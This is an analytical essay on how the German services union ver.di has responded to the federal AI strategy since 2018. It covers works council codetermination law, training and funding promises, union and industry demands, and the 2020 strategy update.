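# ver.di's response to the German federal AI strategy since 2018

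## The federal AI strategy and German codetermination

ver.di, short for Vereinte Dienstleistungsgewerkschaft (United Services Union), is Germany's trade union for service workers in private companies and in public employment. In November 2018 the German federal government adopted a national strategy for artificial intelligence. Since then ver.di has pressed the government to give workers a say over AI systems, to pay for training and to protect working conditions.

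Five unions merged to form ver.di in 2001. At the end of 2023 it had about 1.9 million members, making it the second largest union in the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB), after the metalworkers' union IG Metall. Its members include nurses, bus drivers, shop assistants, bank clerks, postal workers, journalists, town hall and federal agency staff, and some self-employed people. Most of its everyday work is collective bargaining. In February 2026, for instance, it reached a pay settlement for public employees in the third round of talks and then put the result to an online vote of its members (ver.di, 2026).

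AI can affect nearly all of these occupations. The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) lists uses such as answering citizens' requests in public offices, running banking processes, planning freight, supporting nurses and teachers, "robot journalism" and sorting job applications. Much service work consists of conversations, records and text. A program that helps with such work can usually also log who did what and how fast, so the same program can change a job, put it at risk and track the performance of the person who does it.

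German unions judge such changes against a standard they call good work (*Gute Arbeit*), meaning work that is secure, healthy and fairly paid, and over which workers have some influence. The DGB measures this with an annual survey, the DGB-Index Gute Arbeit. The survey asks employees about eleven aspects of their jobs, including workload, working hours, pay, job security, training and room to shape their own tasks, and converts the answers into a score from 0 to 100. A job that scores at least 80 counts as good work. The DGB's *Personalreport Öffentlicher Dienst 2025* (2025) used the index to examine how staff shortages affect public employees. An AI system that raises output can therefore still fall short of the unions' standard if it also speeds up work or takes decisions away from employees.

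### What a works council could do in 2018

Codetermination is the legal right of elected employee representatives to take part in certain employer decisions. In a private company the representatives form a works council (*Betriebsrat*), which employees may elect in any establishment with at least five permanent staff. Many establishments have no works council, and in 2018 only about four in ten private-sector employees worked in an establishment with one. The works council is legally separate from the union. ver.di negotiates collective agreements, while codetermination rights belong to the council. But many council members belong to a union, and unions train and advise them, which is why ver.di cares about the wording of works council law.

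The Works Constitution Act (*Betriebsverfassungsgesetz*) gives works councils rights that differ greatly in strength. On some matters the employer need only inform the council and hear its views. Section 90, for example, requires an employer planning new technical equipment, working procedures or workplaces to present the plans to the council in good time, with the documents, and discuss their effects on staff. The employer may then go ahead over the council's objections. The labour lawyer Thomas Klebe started from this duty to inform in *Algorithmen sind ein Fall für den Betriebsrat* (2019), an article in Böckler Impuls, the newsletter of the unions' Hans Böckler Foundation. He held that the information about AI had to be early and comprehensive, and that the company's economic committee and supervisory board might need it too.

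Klebe also pointed to job security as an area where works councils could act. Section 92a lets them propose ways to save or create jobs, such as retraining or reorganising work. The employer has to discuss the proposals and give reasons for turning them down, but need not accept them.

The employer cannot act alone on a closed list of subjects. The most important of these for AI is section 87(1) no. 6, which covers the introduction and use of technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long read "designed to" as "capable of", whatever the employer intends. Almost any software that records its users is capable of monitoring them, so the rule covers most office systems, not just the cameras and time clocks its wording suggests.

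If a call centre wants to use a program that transcribes and rates calls, management must first reach an agreement with the works council. This is usually a written works agreement that settles which data the program collects, who may see them, how long the company keeps them and whether a bad rating may have consequences. Until then the company may not use the program, and the council can go to court to stop it. If the talks fail, either side can call a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from both sides and a neutral chair, and the board's ruling replaces the missing agreement. The council's "veto" therefore lets it delay a system and bargain over its use, but not keep it out for good if the board finds acceptable terms.

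The rule is also limited by its purpose, which is to protect employees from surveillance. A council can use it to bargain over ratings and data, and in practice may win other concessions in return for its consent, but the section gives it no right to decide whether the call centre needs fewer people once the program runs. If the change is large enough to count as an alteration of the business under section 111, the employer must negotiate about it, and the council can obtain a social plan that compensates those who lose by the change but cannot forbid it.

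There was already disagreement about whether a rule of this kind suits machine learning. A paper printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, contains the argument that codetermination was made for devices that stayed the same for long periods, and that the traditional rights fall far short where algorithms change quickly and systems keep learning. The call centre example lends support to this objection, because the two sides base their agreement on how the program works when they sign, and a later update may make it infer things about employees that nobody discussed. However, section 87 covers the use of a device as well as its introduction, so a council can demand new talks when the use changes. The council's difficulty is more practical, because it first has to notice the change and understand it.

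### Staff councils in public employment

Public authorities have staff councils (*Personalräte*) instead, under separate laws. The Federal Staff Representation Act applies to federal agencies, and each of the sixteen German states (*Länder*) has its own act for its ministries, schools, police and municipalities. In 2018 the federal act contained a rule on monitoring devices almost identical to section 87(1) no. 6. However, a conciliation board cannot always bind a minister as it binds a company, because the Federal Constitutional Court held in 1995 that decisions that significantly affect the exercise of public office must rest with someone answerable to parliament.

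The Works Constitution Act does not cover public-sector staff councils. This matters more to ver.di than to an industrial union because so many of its members work for the state. It also limits what any federal strategy can do for them, since most public employees work for Länder and municipalities, and amending the Act does not change their staff councils' rights.

### How the government drew up the strategy

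The ministries of economic affairs under Peter Altmaier, research under Anja Karliczek, and labour under Hubertus Heil led the drafting of the strategy. In answer to questions from the Left party, the federal government told the Bundestag that the Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgesellschaft (think tank on the digital working society) handled this work within the labour ministry (Bundesregierung, 2018). The labour ministry, which is responsible for codetermination law, was therefore involved in the drafting from the beginning.

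On 18 July 2018 the cabinet adopted a twelve-page key points paper (Bundesregierung 2018), which set the goal of making Germany the world's leading location for AI and promised that the development of AI for the workplace would put working people at the centre. The section on work announced a national training strategy, drawn up together with unions and employers, and a funding programme for trying out AI in companies. The government promised only to review the possibilities for codetermination when companies introduce AI and, if need be, to develop them further.

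The German Federal Government (2018) announced that it would follow the key points by consulting nationwide associations, organisations and institutions "as well as the social partners", the German term for unions and employers' associations. It ran the consultation online and held six specialist forums with invited experts, one of them on research, in Berlin on 13 September. The government reported that it took 109 comments into account. The cabinet adopted the finished strategy on 15 November 2018, less than four months after the key points, and presented it at the Digital Summit in Nuremberg in early December.

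The strategy records conflicting comments from respondents. Some feared that stricter rules would deter investors, while others wanted rules against opaque decisions by AI. On work, participants stressed the role that social partners and employees should play when companies introduce AI. They also noted that someone has to pay for training and release workers to attend it, and some said that many small and medium-sized firms could not spare staff because their order books were full. Civil society groups objected to public relations meant only to win acceptance for AI, and asked for real involvement in shaping it.

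### What the government promised workers

By November the government had made a firmer commitment on codetermination. It announced amendments to named sections of the Works Constitution Act, rather than the review it had spoken of earlier, but did not attribute the change to any particular submission. The promises compare with existing law as follows.

| Subject | Works council's position in 2018 | Promise in the strategy |
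|---|---|---|
| Planned equipment and working procedures (section 90) | Information and consultation | Amend the section to state that it includes AI |
| Devices that can monitor staff (section 87(1) no. 6) | Agreement required | Enable employer and council to agree on an outside IT expert |
| Criteria for hiring, transfers and dismissals (section 95) | Agreement required | Amend the Act to state that the right also applies when AI is used |
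| Continuing training (sections 96 to 98) | Consultation, with agreement required on some points | Strengthen the council's right to initiate training |
| Employees' personal data | No separate statute | Explore a workers' data protection act |

The changes to sections 90 and 95 would not have given works councils a new veto. Both sections were already broad enough to cover AI, and the government itself described the amendments as clarifications. The clarifications had some value, because a council that can point to the word "AI" in the Act need not first argue about whether a chatbot is technical equipment. But if an AI system changed jobs without being able to monitor anyone, the employer would still only have to inform the council and discuss the system with it. Ius Laboris, an international alliance of employment law firms, said it remained to be seen how the legislature would write the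 clarifications into the Act. Parliament did not add them until 2021.

The promise about experts addressed a real weakness. A works council has to judge complicated software, often quickly, and its members are nurses or clerks by training. But section 80(3) of the Act already allowed a council to call in an expert by agreement with the employer, who pays. An employer who wanted to delay could dispute whether an expert was necessary and leave the council to go to court. A new provision that also required agreement would help mainly where relations were already good.

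The government justified codetermination and early staff involvement largely by their effect on acceptance. The strategy says that they build trust among staff before AI comes into use, and that companies need this trust to introduce AI successfully. Heil made the same argument when the cabinet adopted the strategy, saying that involvement was the basis for acceptance and acceptance the condition for productivity gains. A union can agree with this and still want more, because if the purpose of participation is to make AI acceptable, a works council's rejection of a system looks like a failure of the process. Under the Works Constitution Act, the right of codetermination exists partly so that councils can refuse.

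The strategy covered training in more detail than codetermination. The cabinet had approved a draft Opportunities for Qualifications Act in September 2018. From 2019, the act was to open public support for training to employees whose jobs technology might replace, others affected by structural change and those retraining for occupations short of staff, regardless of age, earlier education or company size. The state would pay part of the course fees and part of the wages during training, with higher grants for small and medium-sized firms. The federal government was to develop a National Further Training Strategy with the social partners and the Länder, to follow in summer 2019.

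The German Federal Government also promised an observatory to follow the effects of AI on work and society, regional centres for research on work, and "innovation spaces" in which companies could test AI while the social partners and researchers observed. It would examine how to audit AI for use in companies. Staff councils are mentioned only as recipients of training and advice, alongside works councils, and the government named no change to their rights. For freelancers and people who work through online platforms, it planned a "House of the Self-employed" with information on organising and ways to improve pay.

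The chapter on regulation contains a phrase close to union language. In the official English version, the government called for a broad discussion to define the goals of "decent work by design". The idea behind good work by design is that working conditions and participation should be part of an AI system's design from the start, because most of the choices have been made by the time a works council sees the finished product. The strategy invites discussion of what this should mean but does not require developers or employers to act on it.

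### The money

In July the ministries were told to finance their measures from existing budget plans. The November text set out about €3 billion in funding for the years up to 2025, of which the 2019 federal budget supplied €500 million for that year and the following ones. The rest was less certain because it depended on a share of future growth in research funding, as Germany moved towards its target of spending 3.5 per cent of national output on research and development. The government expected business, science and the Länder to at least double the total.

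It is hard to tell how much of this funding would reach employees, because the chapter on work and the labour market does not specify an amount, and the best-known single commitment, at least 100 new AI professorships, is for research. In June 2020 the governing coalition added €2 billion as part of its pandemic response, raising planned spending to €5 billion by 2025. In its December 2020 update, the German Federal Government (2020) planned to use the increase particularly for supercomputers, access to data, AI research centres and their links with regional business.

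## What ver.di asked for in 2018 and 2019

A search found neither a submission by ver.di to the 2018 consultation nor a statement by the union on the finished strategy. The closest substitute is ver.di's first set of positions on AI, *Wozu, was und wie sollen Algorithmen lernen?* (For what purpose, what and how should algorithms learn?), which dates from November 2018 and May 2019. Müller (2023) listed the main points in *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI) als Herausforderung für die Mitbestimmung*, a talk she gave as head of the union's department for innovation and good work.

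Müller's abridged list is in note form and gives hardly any reasons. The reasons are in ver.di's *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung erproben* (2024). The union's North Rhine-Westphalia branch sent this statement to the state parliament on 9 January 2024, in response to a motion by the liberal FDP to try out AI in public offices. The statement's headings match the early list almost word for word, so it is a fair guide to what ver.di had meant. But its wording is from 2024, when chatbots were already common in offices, and some of its demands, such as protection for whistleblowers, are missing from Müller's list.

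Some of ver.di's demands predated the strategy. In *Dienstleistungen gestalten*, Kramer and Mueller (2017) called for wider codetermination and for safety rules on the new hazards of digital work. Mühlberg, the head of ver.di's digitalisation project group, spoke at a data protection conference in Kiel on 10 September 2018, while the government was consulting on its key points. In the talk, *Gemeinwohl, Demokratie und Gute Arbeit in der digitalen Gesellschaft*, Mühlberg (2018) demanded an employee data protection act and algorithms that works councils can understand. The talk was not a submission to the consultation, but it shows what the union was asking for in those weeks.

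The positions begin with the purpose of AI. In the 2024 version, ver.di wanted politicians, researchers, unions, employers and civil society to negotiate a shared vision for AI in Germany and turn it into binding ethical and social standards. The standards would specify each system's purpose, and a named body would be responsible for it. ver.di also wanted red lines, such as a ban on autonomous weapons, and a duty to label chatbots. It did not say who would settle disagreements in this debate or how long it might take. Until the debate ended, companies that wanted to use AI were to hold the same discussion with their staff and works councils.

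### Research money and the gains from AI

ver.di asked for more research on AI safety and on AI at work, and for more technology assessment, which means studying the likely effects of a technology before it spreads. ver.di argued that AI is especially complex and that thorough testing therefore has to come before use, an approach it called "conceptual deceleration". This is the easiest of its demands to reconcile with the strategy, which promised an observatory and regional centres for research on work. The disagreement is about pace. On the eve of the cabinet's decision, Bitkom (2018), the association of Germany's digital industry, welcomed the government's commitment to speed up.

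ver.di's demand about the money from AI was more ambitious. According to Müller, the early positions called for putting some of the gains into social insurance and for shortening working hours as one answer to job losses. By 2024 ver.di had a more detailed proposal, under which companies would disclose their efficiency gains and part of the money would go to health, care, education and transport, where it would create jobs. Workers would also get a share, through real wages that rise at least as fast as productivity, shorter hours, or both.

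The case for this is stronger in Germany than in a country that funds welfare mainly through general taxation. German employers and employees pay a percentage of wages into health, pension and unemployment insurance. If an insurance company replaces 100 clerks with software, it can sell as many policies as before, but the contributions on 100 salaries disappear and the unemployment fund may have to pay benefits. An understaffed nursing home gains nothing from the insurer's higher profit, because its income comes largely from care insurance, residents and public budgets. ver.di also wanted everyone in paid work to belong to the statutory insurance system, partly because it expected platform work to replace some regular jobs.

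ver.di named no tax, levy or rate in its proposal, and gains from AI are hard to isolate. For example, a company that handles more claims after buying new software may also have reorganised its departments that year. A levy on AI alone would also give companies a reason to avoid labelling their software as AI. An ordinary tax on profits would avoid both problems, but the money would compete with every other use of the budget. The wage demand is more practical because ver.di can pursue it in collective bargaining without waiting for parliament.

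### Time to train

ver.di's main proposal on training was state-funded part-time training (*Weiterbildungsteilzeit*). A bank clerk whose job is changing could, say, cut her week from 38 hours to 25 and spend the rest of the time on a course, while the state replaced part of the pay she lost. ver.di justified this by the speed at which AI changes work: people need to be able to retrain throughout their careers without leaving their jobs. It also supported the DGB unions' call for a nationwide training law and a right to training. In 2018 most Länder gave employees a few days of educational leave a year, but Bavaria and Saxony had no such law, and a few days are too short to learn a new occupation.

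Even with the grants under the Opportunities for Qualifications Act, employees needed their employer to agree to release them for training. A legal right to training would have let employees decide for themselves, and a part-time option would have made training affordable for people who cannot live on a reduced wage.

Bitkom's consultation submission of 25 September, *Stellungnahme zu den Eckpunkten der Bundesregierung für eine Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), proposed using the tax system instead. Employees and the self-employed would deduct the cost of any training without an upper limit, and employers' training subsidies could be tax-free. Bitkom also expected short online courses and small certificates to become more important. These measures are simple to administer and would have reached freelancers, some of whom belong to ver.di. But a tax deduction is worth most to people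 with high incomes. A part-time shop assistant who pays little income tax would save little and would still have to find time for the training.

ver.di's plan has a weakness that Bitkom's does not. A right to shorter hours would make the staff shortage at small firms worse for as long as the training lasted. Public money can replace the clerk's wage, but it cannot easily find a second clerk for 13 hours a week.

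### A say before the system exists

ver.di modelled its demand for good work by design on "privacy by design", the requirement in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that developers build privacy into a system from the start. It wanted the same principle to apply to all working conditions, with employees and their representatives taking part in designing systems and assessing their effects. It cited a DGB survey in which people who had influence over the introduction of technology felt less at its mercy. The survey result fits ver.di's argument but does not prove it, because employers who consult their staff may also treat them better in other ways.

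Most employers buy their AI. A works council at a German bank has no rights against a software company in California, so for the bank's employees the design stage is in effect when management specifies what it wants to buy. Müller described an ethics code that works councils could use as a checklist at that point, covering the purchase of AI as well as its development. Mühlberg had added in 2018 that codetermination requires people to be able to understand how a program works and what it may lead to, and to still be able to change it, neither of which is possible with a black box.

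ver.di also wanted rights of initiative, which let a council put a subject on the table itself instead of waiting for the employer to act. In its 2024 wording, ver.di listed training, working time, the processing of employee data, staff planning and planned outsourcing. Works councils already had some of this in 2018. They could demand training when an employer's plans made employees' skills insufficient, and they had a say over when the working day starts and ends. Staff planning and outsourcing would have been the big change, since on these the employer had to listen but could normally decide alone. ver.di did not spell out whether a conciliation board would rule if the employer rejected a council's proposal. Without such a ruling, the new right would add little to the existing right to make suggestions.

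ver.di wanted staff councils in public employment to have equivalent rights. Mühlberg pointed out that a central authority may choose software for offices all over the country, so that local staff councils face a decision already made. Private companies have this problem less often. She wanted rules for cooperation between federal, Länder and municipal staff councils that would leave as much as possible to the local level. She also wanted unions to take part in the work of the IT Planning Council, in which the federal government and the Länder coordinate public IT.

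ver.di also proposed three measures to make these rights usable. A permanent advisory service would help works councils with AI, so they would not have to argue with the employer over each expert. An employee data protection act would replace general clauses with specific rules and would also protect private-sector employees without a works council, who were the majority. Employers would have to carry out a hazard assessment before introducing AI.

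German law already required employers to assess hazards at work, including mental strain, and gave works councils a say in how they did so. ver.di's demand was therefore less new than it sounds. The 2024 statement added more substantial demands: a separate regulation on mental hazards, regular checks once the system is running, more inspectors, and effective penalties for employers who skip the assessment. ver.di feared that AI would speed up work and leave employees less room to decide for themselves, which is also why it preferred systems that assist people to autonomous ones.

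### An AI assistant in a call centre

Suppose a call centre with 300 agents plans to buy an AI assistant that listens to calls and suggests answers on the agent's screen. It also estimates from agents' voices whether they are tired or irritated, and sends sales calls to whichever agent seems to be in the best mood.

ver.di's AI congress in May 2019 had a session on software from the company Tawny that was supposed to calculate employees' moods from biometric data. According to the programme published by Wissenschaftsjahr, a public science campaign, one pilot project examined who was in a fit state to hold a sales conversation. Tawny's managing director spoke alongside a works council member from Deutsche Telekom's service company and a law professor. Eight months earlier, Mühlberg had demanded that call centres not be allowed to measure employees' emotions and use AI to assign work on that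 basis.

| Matter | Works council's position in 2018 | Position under ver.di's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant should do | Information and discussion, then management decides | Council and agents take part from the first specification |
| How it works | Outside expert by agreement with the employer, or after a court case | Standing advice, and a duty to make the program understandable |
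| Mood estimates | Council can refuse, and a conciliation board decides | Employee data protection act forbids them, even where there is no council |
| Strain on agents | General duty to assess hazards, with a say for the council | Assessment before launch and regular checks, with penalties |
| Retraining | Agreement required if agents' skills no longer suffice | Wider right to initiate training, plus state-funded part-time training |
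| Number of agents | Proposals, and a social plan if the cuts are large enough | Right of initiative on staff planning and outsourcing |

In 2018 the council could already have used its veto over monitoring devices to press for the removal of the mood estimates. It had much less power over the pace of work. Suppose agents handle ten calls an hour, averaging six minutes each. If the assistant cuts the average to five minutes and management raises the target to twelve calls, the same number of calls needs 250 agents instead of 300, and those who remain have no more time between calls than before.

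With a right of initiative, the council could propose a target of eleven calls. Agents would gain five minutes an hour, and the centre would need about 273 of them, saving the wages of 27 jobs instead of 50. If the employer refused and a conciliation board could rule on the proposal, the board's outside chair would decide how many people the company employs. This is the main objection to ver.di's plan, because the chair would not bear the losses if the call centre's clients moved to a cheaper competitor. The reply is that the agents bear the strain of the faster pace, and in 2018 they had no comparable way to bargain over it.

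Some companies met part of ver.di's demands without new legislation. Müller cited the insurer Ergo, where a bot reads medical assessors' reports for care insurance and passes unclear cases to staff. ver.di had negotiated a collective agreement there, and the works council had agreed a procedure for AI. One clerk found that the bot was a relief and made her work more interesting, and her department had not shrunk. This is a single account from a company with well-organised employees, so it is weak evidence about call centres with no works council.

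Müller also described a project, closer to the example, that ran from September 2020 to August 2023. Customer service staff at several companies, including Deutsche Telekom's service company, worked with IT departments to identify what the staff needed from AI tools. They discussed training and workload as well as the tools' performance. Both ver.di and the national employers' confederation supported the project, which suggests that employers object less to early participation than to a binding right to it.

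### What Bitkom wanted

Bitkom's submission reprinted the government's promise to review workplace codetermination but neither discussed it nor argued against codetermination. About 65 experts from member companies, start-ups and research contributed to the text, and they picked the three most important measures for each chapter of the key points. On work, Bitkom chose international AI observatories, a strategy for skilled workers and the national training strategy. It wanted unions and employers to help shape the training strategy, and it supported the planned trials of AI in companies as long as small firms could get the funding too.

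Bitkom was optimistic about AI at work, though it expected demand for many routine tasks to disappear. It thought AI would relieve people of repetitive and exhausting work and make each employee more productive, while new occupations would emerge and social services, education and culture would gain standing. Its main concerns were that Germany would fall behind and that employees would not learn quickly enough. Managers often did not know what AI could do for their industry, and no European country had nearly as many AI start-ups as the United States or China.

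These premises support a better argument against ver.di's programme than the one Bitkom offered. If every AI system needs agreement at the design stage, and again whenever it changes, German companies will adopt AI later, and the work may go to companies abroad whose employees have no say. A works council cannot protect jobs at a company that has lost its customers. On this view, public money should be used to train people and let companies experiment.

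ver.di can answer that speed has no value for employees if they do not share in what it earns. Bitkom left it to the market to turn higher productivity into better jobs, and its submission contains no means for call centre agents to claim any part of the saved minute. Early participation can also prevent expensive mistakes, because agents know which customers' questions a script cannot answer. This second argument would appeal to employers too, but it supports consultation more than a veto. The case for a veto has to rest on the first, which is about who gets the gains.

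The two organisations wanted opposite things on working time. Bitkom called for "self-determination" in working hours and wanted to adapt the legal rules on breaks and rest periods to digital work. Mühlberg also spoke of more self-determination, but meant a right to log off and less surveillance. Under Bitkom's proposal, an agent who could choose to answer messages at eleven at night would have more freedom, as long as her manager did not come to expect it.

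### Whether the strategy gave work too little weight

The criticism that the government put too little weight on participation and good work is plausible, but it is weak as a claim about how much attention these topics received. The key points paper already had a chapter on work with nine measures, and the final strategy went further on works council law, good work by design and employee data protection.

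The criticism is much stronger when judged by what employees could enforce. Four of the nine measures in the July chapter, which Bitkom reprinted, concerned international frameworks, observation or exchange. Only one concerned codetermination rights, and it promised a review. The clarifications in the November text would not have let the call centre's council bargain over twelve calls an hour, and they did nothing for a staff council in a town hall.

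Others also noticed the emphasis on business. Fanta and Kurz (2018) wrote in *Eckpunkte für neue KI-Strategie* that the key points paper celebrated the blessings of AI, above all for the German economy. On the day the cabinet adopted the strategy, three members of parliament from the SPD, which was part of the government, promised that their group would not focus only on promoting business during implementation. *Künstliche Intelligenz weitergedacht* (Schüle, Westphal and Tack, 2018) also stressed the common good.

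The DGB, the unions' umbrella body, made the criticism more explicitly, though its verdict is not ver.di's. In its 2020 paper *Künstliche Intelligenz für Gute Arbeit*, the DGB said that AI policy relied heavily on trust and acceptance and remained general, with no concrete proposals for regulating the world of work. Taken literally, this is unfair to the 2018 strategy, but it is fair as a comment on how little the announced amendments would do. In an analysis reported by Böckler Impuls in 2019, Thomas Klebe likewise thought that works councils faced a major challenge and that the legislature should help them.

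ver.di did have access to the government. The labour ministry coordinated its funding for AI trials in companies with the steering group of its New Quality of Work Initiative, in which unions and employers sit together. ver.di attended in March 2018 and May 2019, but it is missing from the attendance list for October 2018, a month before the strategy was adopted, when the DGB and IG Metall were there. Labour minister Hubertus Heil spoke at ver.di's AI congress on 22 May 2019, under the title "Artificial intelligence: who controls whom?". These details come from the Bundesregierung's *Einflussnahme von Interessenvertreterinnen und Interessenvertretern auf die Umsetzung der KI-Strategie* (2019), an answer to the Left party. The Left had also asked whose proposals had found their way into the plans for carrying out the strategy. The ministry replied that it had kept no complete record of the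 position papers it received and could not reconstruct one.

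## The 2020 update and ver.di's assessment of progress

In 2019 ver.di asked about AI in its Innovation Barometer, a survey on the service sector. Müller showed four of the charts in her 2023 talk. Two covered the spread of AI in services and its consequences. According to the headings of the other two, respondents wanted more information and advice on AI, and more strong codetermination rights. A search found no figures from the survey, so it is unclear who took part, how many answered, what share expected heavier workloads or job losses, and how well the answers supported the conclusions in ver.di's headings.

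Union surveys of this kind usually go to works and staff councils. If this one did, its respondents could reliably report whether management had informed them about a new system and whether they understood the documents. Their answers were a weaker guide to how common AI was, because such a sample excludes companies without a council, and councils in a dispute have more reason to respond than those with nothing to report. Many respondents may also have been describing their expectations, since AI was still rare. In its update of the AI strategy, the Bundesregierung (2020) reported that only about 6 per cent of surveyed companies used AI in 2019.

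Later surveys provide firmer figures. ver.di's analysis of the DGB-Index for 2022, which Müller also cited, found that 21 per cent of respondents in the service sector worked with AI. The share was 41 per cent in information and communication, 37 per cent in finance and insurance, and 30 per cent in utilities and waste disposal.

Böckler Impuls (2026) reported that in 2023, 8 per cent of works and staff councils expected AI to cut jobs. By 2025 the share had fallen to 5.5 per cent in private companies and to almost nothing in public employment, while 12.5 per cent of works councils thought AI was creating jobs. These answers count against fears of rapid job losses, but the researchers limited their conclusion to the early phase of adoption. Councils also tend to learn of planned cuts only when management announces them.

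### Ethical guidelines and good work by design

ver.di's ethical guidelines of 2020 are the ethics code that Müller recommended to works councils as a checklist. ver.di also wanted to use them in discussions with others, such as the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German association of computer scientists. Müller listed thirteen headings. Many of them, including transparency, robustness, data quality and freedom from discrimination, could come from any company's AI code. Job security, training opportunities, health and employees' room to make their own decisions are more typical of a union. The first heading concerns a system's purpose and usefulness, so a council that follows the list has to ask whether the workplace needs the system before it asks whether the system is safe.

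Employers can ignore the guidelines unless a works agreement or collective agreement makes them binding. Something close to this happened at Deutsche Telekom in 2022, where a manifesto on AI listed similar criteria, including usefulness, controllability and good work. It also provided for a panel of experts, with equal numbers from both sides, to develop a risk model and recommend limits on risky systems. Employees of a small retailer would find it much harder to get such a panel.

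The DGB took a more legal approach. It had put forward the idea of good work by design in January 2019, and its *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI) für Gute Arbeit* (March 2020) turned the idea into six steps for introducing AI in a workplace. Müller presented the paper as part of the lobbying for good work by design, so ver.di evidently supported it, but the text and its demands are the DGB's.

In the call centre with the AI assistant, management, the works council and the agents would first agree on what the assistant is for and write down the goals so that they can check them later. Second, they would ask the supplier for a kind of package leaflet on the system's criteria, data and limits. They would then settle which employee data the assistant may use and rule out disciplinary consequences. Fourth, they would estimate its effects on jobs, workload and training. After that, they would decide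 who is responsible for what, including whether an agent may reject a suggested answer. The DGB insisted that a human must always make the final decision on hiring, warnings and dismissals. The process would end with a trial period in which agents report problems and the parties can still change the system.

The DGB also suggested "living agreements", which the two sides review and adapt as they learn how a system behaves. Under such an agreement, a software update could lead to new talks without the council first having to argue that the use of the system had changed.

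Such a process takes time, and the DGB acknowledged that it is demanding. Six steps would be too many for a spelling checker. The paper partly addresses this by grading systems according to risk, but the employer and the council would first have to agree on the grade, and employers who wanted to move quickly would have an incentive to favor a low one.

Existing law already allowed employers and councils to work in this way if both wanted to. To make it enforceable, the DGB drew up a ten-point plan for legislation. The central demand was a "procedural" right of codetermination, meaning a binding say in how an employer plans and carries out staff participation. The DGB limited this right to matters already subject to codetermination. The call centre's council could therefore have insisted on a proper process for the assistant's monitoring functions, but would not have gained a vote on the number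 of agents.

Other points went further than the government's 2018 promises. The DGB wanted councils to have the right to bring in an outside expert without needing the employer's prior agreement, which the government had still planned to require. It called for codetermination over all use of employees' personal data, and for a ban on using unlawfully obtained employee data as evidence in court. It also wanted a certification scheme for AI with independent complaints bodies, and a Hippocratic oath for developers. The ten points do not include state-funded part-time training or a share of the gains from AI, two of ver.di's most distinctive demands.

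### Schröder's scorecard

The Bundestag had its own study commission (*Enquete-Kommission*) on AI, made up of 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts. The commission and its project groups held 94 meetings over two years. Their report of 28 October 2020 runs to about 800 pages and covers the economy, the state, health, work and education, mobility, and the media. Members attached 71 opinions dissenting from parts of it.

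Lothar Schröder, a member of ver.di's national board until September 2019, sat on the commission as a union expert. René Röspel, an SPD member of parliament, chaired its group on work, education and research. In November 2020 Schröder and Röspel (2020) published a selection of passages for union readers. They chose the passages partly for their relevance to existing union positions and partly so that unions could quote them when lobbying parliament. The selection begins with a scorecard by Schröder alone, rating how far the commission had taken up 21 of ver.di's demands.

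He marked 15 demands as met, 4 as partly met and 2 as unmet. Among those he considered met were:

- a ban on autonomous weapons
- a duty to label chatbots
- a binding check for hazards before an AI system comes into use
- the earliest possible involvement of employees and their representatives
- support and advice for works councils
- more research on AI safety and on work.

The four partly met demands were a fair distribution of work, stronger social insurance with contributions from platform operators, a legal right to lifelong training, and an employee data protection act. The two unmet ones were state-funded part-time training and protection for whistleblowers.

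Schröder's scorecard covers the commission's recommendations, which the government was free to ignore, not the government's AI strategy. He had sat on the commission for two years, so he had some reason to see its work as a success. But he also knew the negotiations at first hand, and he acknowledged that the prominent proposal for part-time training had failed. His ratings are the closest thing to a progress report from ver.di's side in 2020, but he presented them as his own conviction, and they are not a formal verdict by the union.

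The score of 15 out of 21 overstates how well the commission met the demands. Some of the demands overlap. One calls for a binding check for hazards before AI comes into use and another for ruling out hazards from the start, and Schröder marked both as met. Others are goals that a commission can endorse but no recommendation can fulfil, such as the demand that more jobs be created than AI destroys, which he also marked green. None of the 21 demands was for a new veto or a right of initiative for works councils. The two demands closest to codetermination concern early involvement and advice, so a reader could conclude from the list that codetermination was in good shape.

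The mixed and negative ratings fall mostly on demands that would have cost the state or companies money or given individuals an enforceable claim. A right to training would have done both. By contrast, 38 people from different parties and professions can fairly easily agree that AI should make work easier. Some of the green marks are also open to question. Schröder and Röspel reprinted a recommendation to avoid treating all AI systems as suspect and to restrict new requirements to high-risk uses. This is compatible with a binding hazard check for every system only if existing workplace safety law already requires the check.

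### What the update added for workers

The cabinet adopted the update on 2 December 2020, less than a month after the Bundestag had debated the commission's report. The government wrote that it was taking up relevant ideas from the commission in every field, but did not identify them. It had held seven forums with experts, one of them on rules for the human-centred use of AI in work and society. The main new themes were the pandemic, the environment and international cooperation, and the government's stated aim was to strengthen Germany in international competition.

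On work, the federal government mostly extended programmes that had begun after 2018. The labour ministry's new AI observatory would study how people and AI systems interact at work, with unions among the groups taking part, and publish its first indicators in 2021. Regional "future centres" (*Zukunftszentren*), which advised companies and employees in eastern Germany, would expand nationwide and help them introduce AI with staff participation. The government also promised more money for trials in which companies or public authorities test AI together with their employees. All of these programmes could help employers who wanted to involve staff, but they put no pressure on others to do so.

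The December 2020 update mentions codetermination only once, in a sentence on the new challenges that AI creates for it, for employee data protection, and for unions and employers. It does not repeat the government's 2018 promise to amend the Works Constitution Act or give a date for the amendments. The government had not dropped the plan, however, and parliament passed amendments in 2021. The government also announced a survey of where AI made changes to labour and social law necessary, and said that it would then examine possible proposals. It wrote that existing protection against physical and mental hazards must not become weaker, and planned to build up expertise on AI in workplace safety. This partly meets ver.di's demand for hazard assessments, although it only maintains an existing duty.

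Participation is more prominent in the chapter on society, where the government argued that affected groups can contribute more of their knowledge the earlier they become involved. This is close to the reasoning behind good work by design, but the measures that follow are for civil society. A Civic Innovation Platform would help people with ideas for socially useful AI find partners, and a Civic Data Lab would help organisations share data. A nurse, for example, could use the platform to propose a better rota program, but it would give her no say over the one her hospital had already ordered.

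The government planned standard procedures for deciding on, buying and running AI in public administration, and named participation as one of the conditions for trust in such systems. Mühlberg had described in 2018 how local staff councils face decisions already made at the centre. Standard procedures could ease this problem if staff councils helped to write them, but they could also make it worse by fixing more of the choices centrally. The update does not assign staff councils any role in the matter.

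The government said it would give AI skills more attention in the National Further Training Strategy. It planned an online portal that uses AI to guide people to vocational courses, and a competition for digital training platforms. It also promised to support AI modules in the training of health and care workers, and became patron of a free online course on the basics of AI. These measures make courses easier to find and cheaper to take, but they do not give workers the time off or replacement pay that ver.di's part-time scheme would have provided.

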